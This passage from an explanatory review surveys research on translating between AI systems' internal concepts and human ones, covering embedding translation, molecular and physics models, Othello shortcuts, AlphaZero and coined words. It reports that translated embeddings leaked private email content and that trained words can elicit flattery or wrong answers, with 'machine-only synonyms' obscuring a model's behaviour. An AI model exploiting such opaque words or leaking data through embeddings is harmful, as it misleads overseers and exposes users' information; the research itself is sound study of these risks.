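|---|---|
| New passages like those used in training | 82–100% |
| Tweets (800 to choose from) | 53–100% |
| Medical records (8,192 to choose from) | 1–60% |
| From a text model to CLIP, trained on images and text | 0–35% |
| From CLIP to a text model | 0–72% |

The method is also delicate. For one pair of models, accuracy fell from 91 per cent to zero when the researchers removed either the requirement about similar passages or the one about translating there and back. Training was unstable, so they ran it several times and kept the best result. With 50,000 embeddings from one of the models instead of a million, accuracy was still 81 per cent, but with 10,000 it was 1 per cent.

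This is better evidence of shared structure than a similarity score, because the translations preserve content. For some pairs of models, an existing program could reconstruct enough text from translated embeddings to reveal information from 80 per cent of the company emails in a sample, according to an AI judge. However, picking the right passage out of thousands only requires keeping what distinguishes it from the rest, so a translator could succeed at this and still lose a detail its user cared about. The medical results are a more direct concern for ontology translation, because accuracy fell sharply when the subject was far from the training text.

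All of these models were trained on human writing, so they may agree because they learned the same categories and mistakes from it. Photographs have the same problem to a lesser degree, because people choose what to photograph. This shared source matters little for communicating with current language models, and it supports Dearnaley's point that such models absorb human ontologies from their training text. But the models' agreement is weak evidence about a system that learns mainly from experiments or its own actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that convergence is largely unexplored for models that predict the effects of actions.

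### Models of molecules and materials

Scientific models partly avoid the problem, because many of them learn from physical calculations instead of human descriptions. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take the positions of atoms in space as input, some a molecule written as a string of letters, and others a protein's sequence or structure. The comparison also included general language models.

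Models that read molecules as strings and models that read atomic positions had more similar representations than vision models and language models do. The small molecules in this test were close to their most stable shapes, so the string nearly determines where the atoms are, and both kinds of model received much the same information. Among models that predict a material's energy, the more accurate ones represented materials more like the best model did.

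This trend may only reflect the data the models were trained on. Edamadaka and colleagues found that, on familiar materials, models trained on the same data resembled each other more than models with the same architecture did. Training on the right data would make a model both more accurate and more like the best one, even if no model had found a universal description of matter. One model, MACE-OFF, was an exception to the trend, since it predicted the energies of small molecules well without resembling the other good models.

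The most useful result for ontology translation came when the researchers gave materials models large molecules unlike anything in their training data. Nearly all the models predicted badly, yet their embeddings contained almost the same information. They had all lost the features needed to describe the molecules. High agreement can therefore be a sign that models are missing the same features, and someone who checks a translation by whether several AI systems agree could be most reassured where all of them are wrong.

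The study also can't show that an AI would invent the concept of atoms for itself, because people chose atoms as the input format and designed the calculations that supplied the answers. The models start with a shared ontology, and the experiment tests what they learn beyond it.

### Learned variables in physics

An unsigned essay, *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, argues that the risk of alien concepts varies by subject. A system that has learned to recognise dogs may have no better way to do it than by the features people use, so its concept of a dog should stay familiar as it improves. People still use much the same concept of a dog as the ancient Greeks did. Concepts in physics and mathematics are more likely to change because better ones keep replacing them, as happened with the Greeks' account of matter.

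In an early experiment, Chen, Huang and colleagues tested whether a system given only videos of moving objects would find the variables that physicists use (*Automated Discovery of Fundamental Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, 2022). One video showed a double pendulum, in which one swinging arm hangs from another. Physicists describe it with four variables: the angle of each arm and how fast each angle is changing. The system came close, with an estimate of 4.7. Two of the variables it found roughly matched the angles, but the researchers couldn't identify the others.

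The unidentified variables aren't necessarily alien concepts. They may have been combinations of the usual four, like the mixtures of a gear's speed and temperature, and someone could in principle separate them. For a video of a fire, the system reported 24 variables, and physicists have no standard list to compare them with.

In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained many networks on the same physics problems from different random starting points and compared the theories the networks learned. As they added more kinds of physical system to the training data, the theories became more alike, although they sometimes remained in separate groups. The networks tended to start with something like Hamiltonian mechanics and move to something like Lagrangian mechanics when the problems became more complex.

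These are two ways of writing the same physics. For a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, the central quantities are

H = p²/(2m) + kx²/2 and L = mv²/2 − kx²/2

where x is position, v is velocity and p is momentum. Both give the same motion, and the rule p = mv translates between them. So two AI systems could disagree about the form of a theory and still be easy to translate. But the researchers had built the networks around the mathematics of these two theories, which limits how strange the results could be.

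A network with no physics built in did much worse. The orbit-predicting network in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* had 109 million parameters and trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. To find its force law, the researchers trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to

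m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, one of which was cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

The network could predict the orbits without using forces, however. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so each planet repeated the same ellipse, and a rule for continuing ellipses was enough. A light planet's path also reveals almost nothing about its mass, which makes the size of the force hard to infer. The difficulty of inferring mass can't be the whole explanation, because a network that used Newton's law should still have shown the force weakening with the square of the distance.

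The ontology a network learns may depend partly on which shortcuts its designers leave open during training. Liu and colleagues found representations of forces in networks that were given only a short stretch of an orbit, which made it harder to predict the motion by continuing an ellipse.

Experiments with the board game Othello show a shortcut of this kind in more detail. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* trained networks to predict the next move from lists of moves, and the move a network rated most likely was legal about 90 per cent of the time or more. The paper then trained a network further to reconstruct the board. The network often misplaced pieces, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. On new tasks, the networks also tended to treat boards with the same legal moves as alike.

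These positions have different prospects for a human player, but the difference is irrelevant to a network that only has to name a legal move. This partly supports Harwood's argument that goals shape concepts. It also shows how a translation could fail even if the AI's ontology contains nothing exotic, because the AI may have merged states that its owner needs to tell apart.

The test shows only which concepts a network uses when it adapts to a small new task, so it could miss information the network contains but doesn't use there. A probe has the opposite weakness, since it can find information the network never uses. An owner who wants to know whether an AI shares a concept would need both kinds of test.

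### Teaching people a machine's concepts

AlphaZero is a better source of unfamiliar concepts than a language model, because it learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment with four grandmasters that Hewitt and colleagues describe, and reported it in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that separated the lines of play it preferred from worse ones. They kept a direction only if another network could learn the concept from examples and the concept reflected something in AlphaZero's games that human games didn't contain.

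The grandmasters first tried to solve positions that illustrated a concept. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in such positions, and finally tried new positions based on the same concept. All four did better at the end than at the beginning. Four players are too few to measure the size of the effect reliably, and practice on similar positions may have helped by itself. A player succeeded by finding AlphaZero's move, which doesn't establish that the player's concept is the same as AlphaZero's.

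Still, the players learned from examples, so the experiment shows a way to translate from a machine's ontology to a person's without relying on existing words. But chess is a favourable case. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* puts chess concepts in a separate category because people invented them for a purpose and they don't describe the structure of reality. Two minds that both want to win at chess have a reason to find the same concepts. An AI working in a field that people have never studied might invent specialised concepts, and there would be no human experts to teach them to.

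To discuss a new concept, and not only use it, people need a name for it. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) developed the proposal to coin new words. They add a word to a language model's vocabulary and train only that word's embedding. The training examples show the behaviour the word should stand for, such as flattery or giving wrong answers. Afterwards, a user can put the word in a request to get that behaviour.

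The researchers then ask the model to explain the new word in ordinary language. This resembles training models to describe activations, but the researchers can easily check the explanation by putting it into a request in place of the new word and seeing whether the model behaves the same way. If it does, the explanation captures at least what the word makes the model do.

People may not understand an explanation that passes this check. Some of the models' explanations contained "machine-only synonyms", ordinary words that produced the right behaviour even though people could see no connection between their meaning and the concept. People can use such a word to control the model, but they would be misled about what the model was doing if they took the word at face value.
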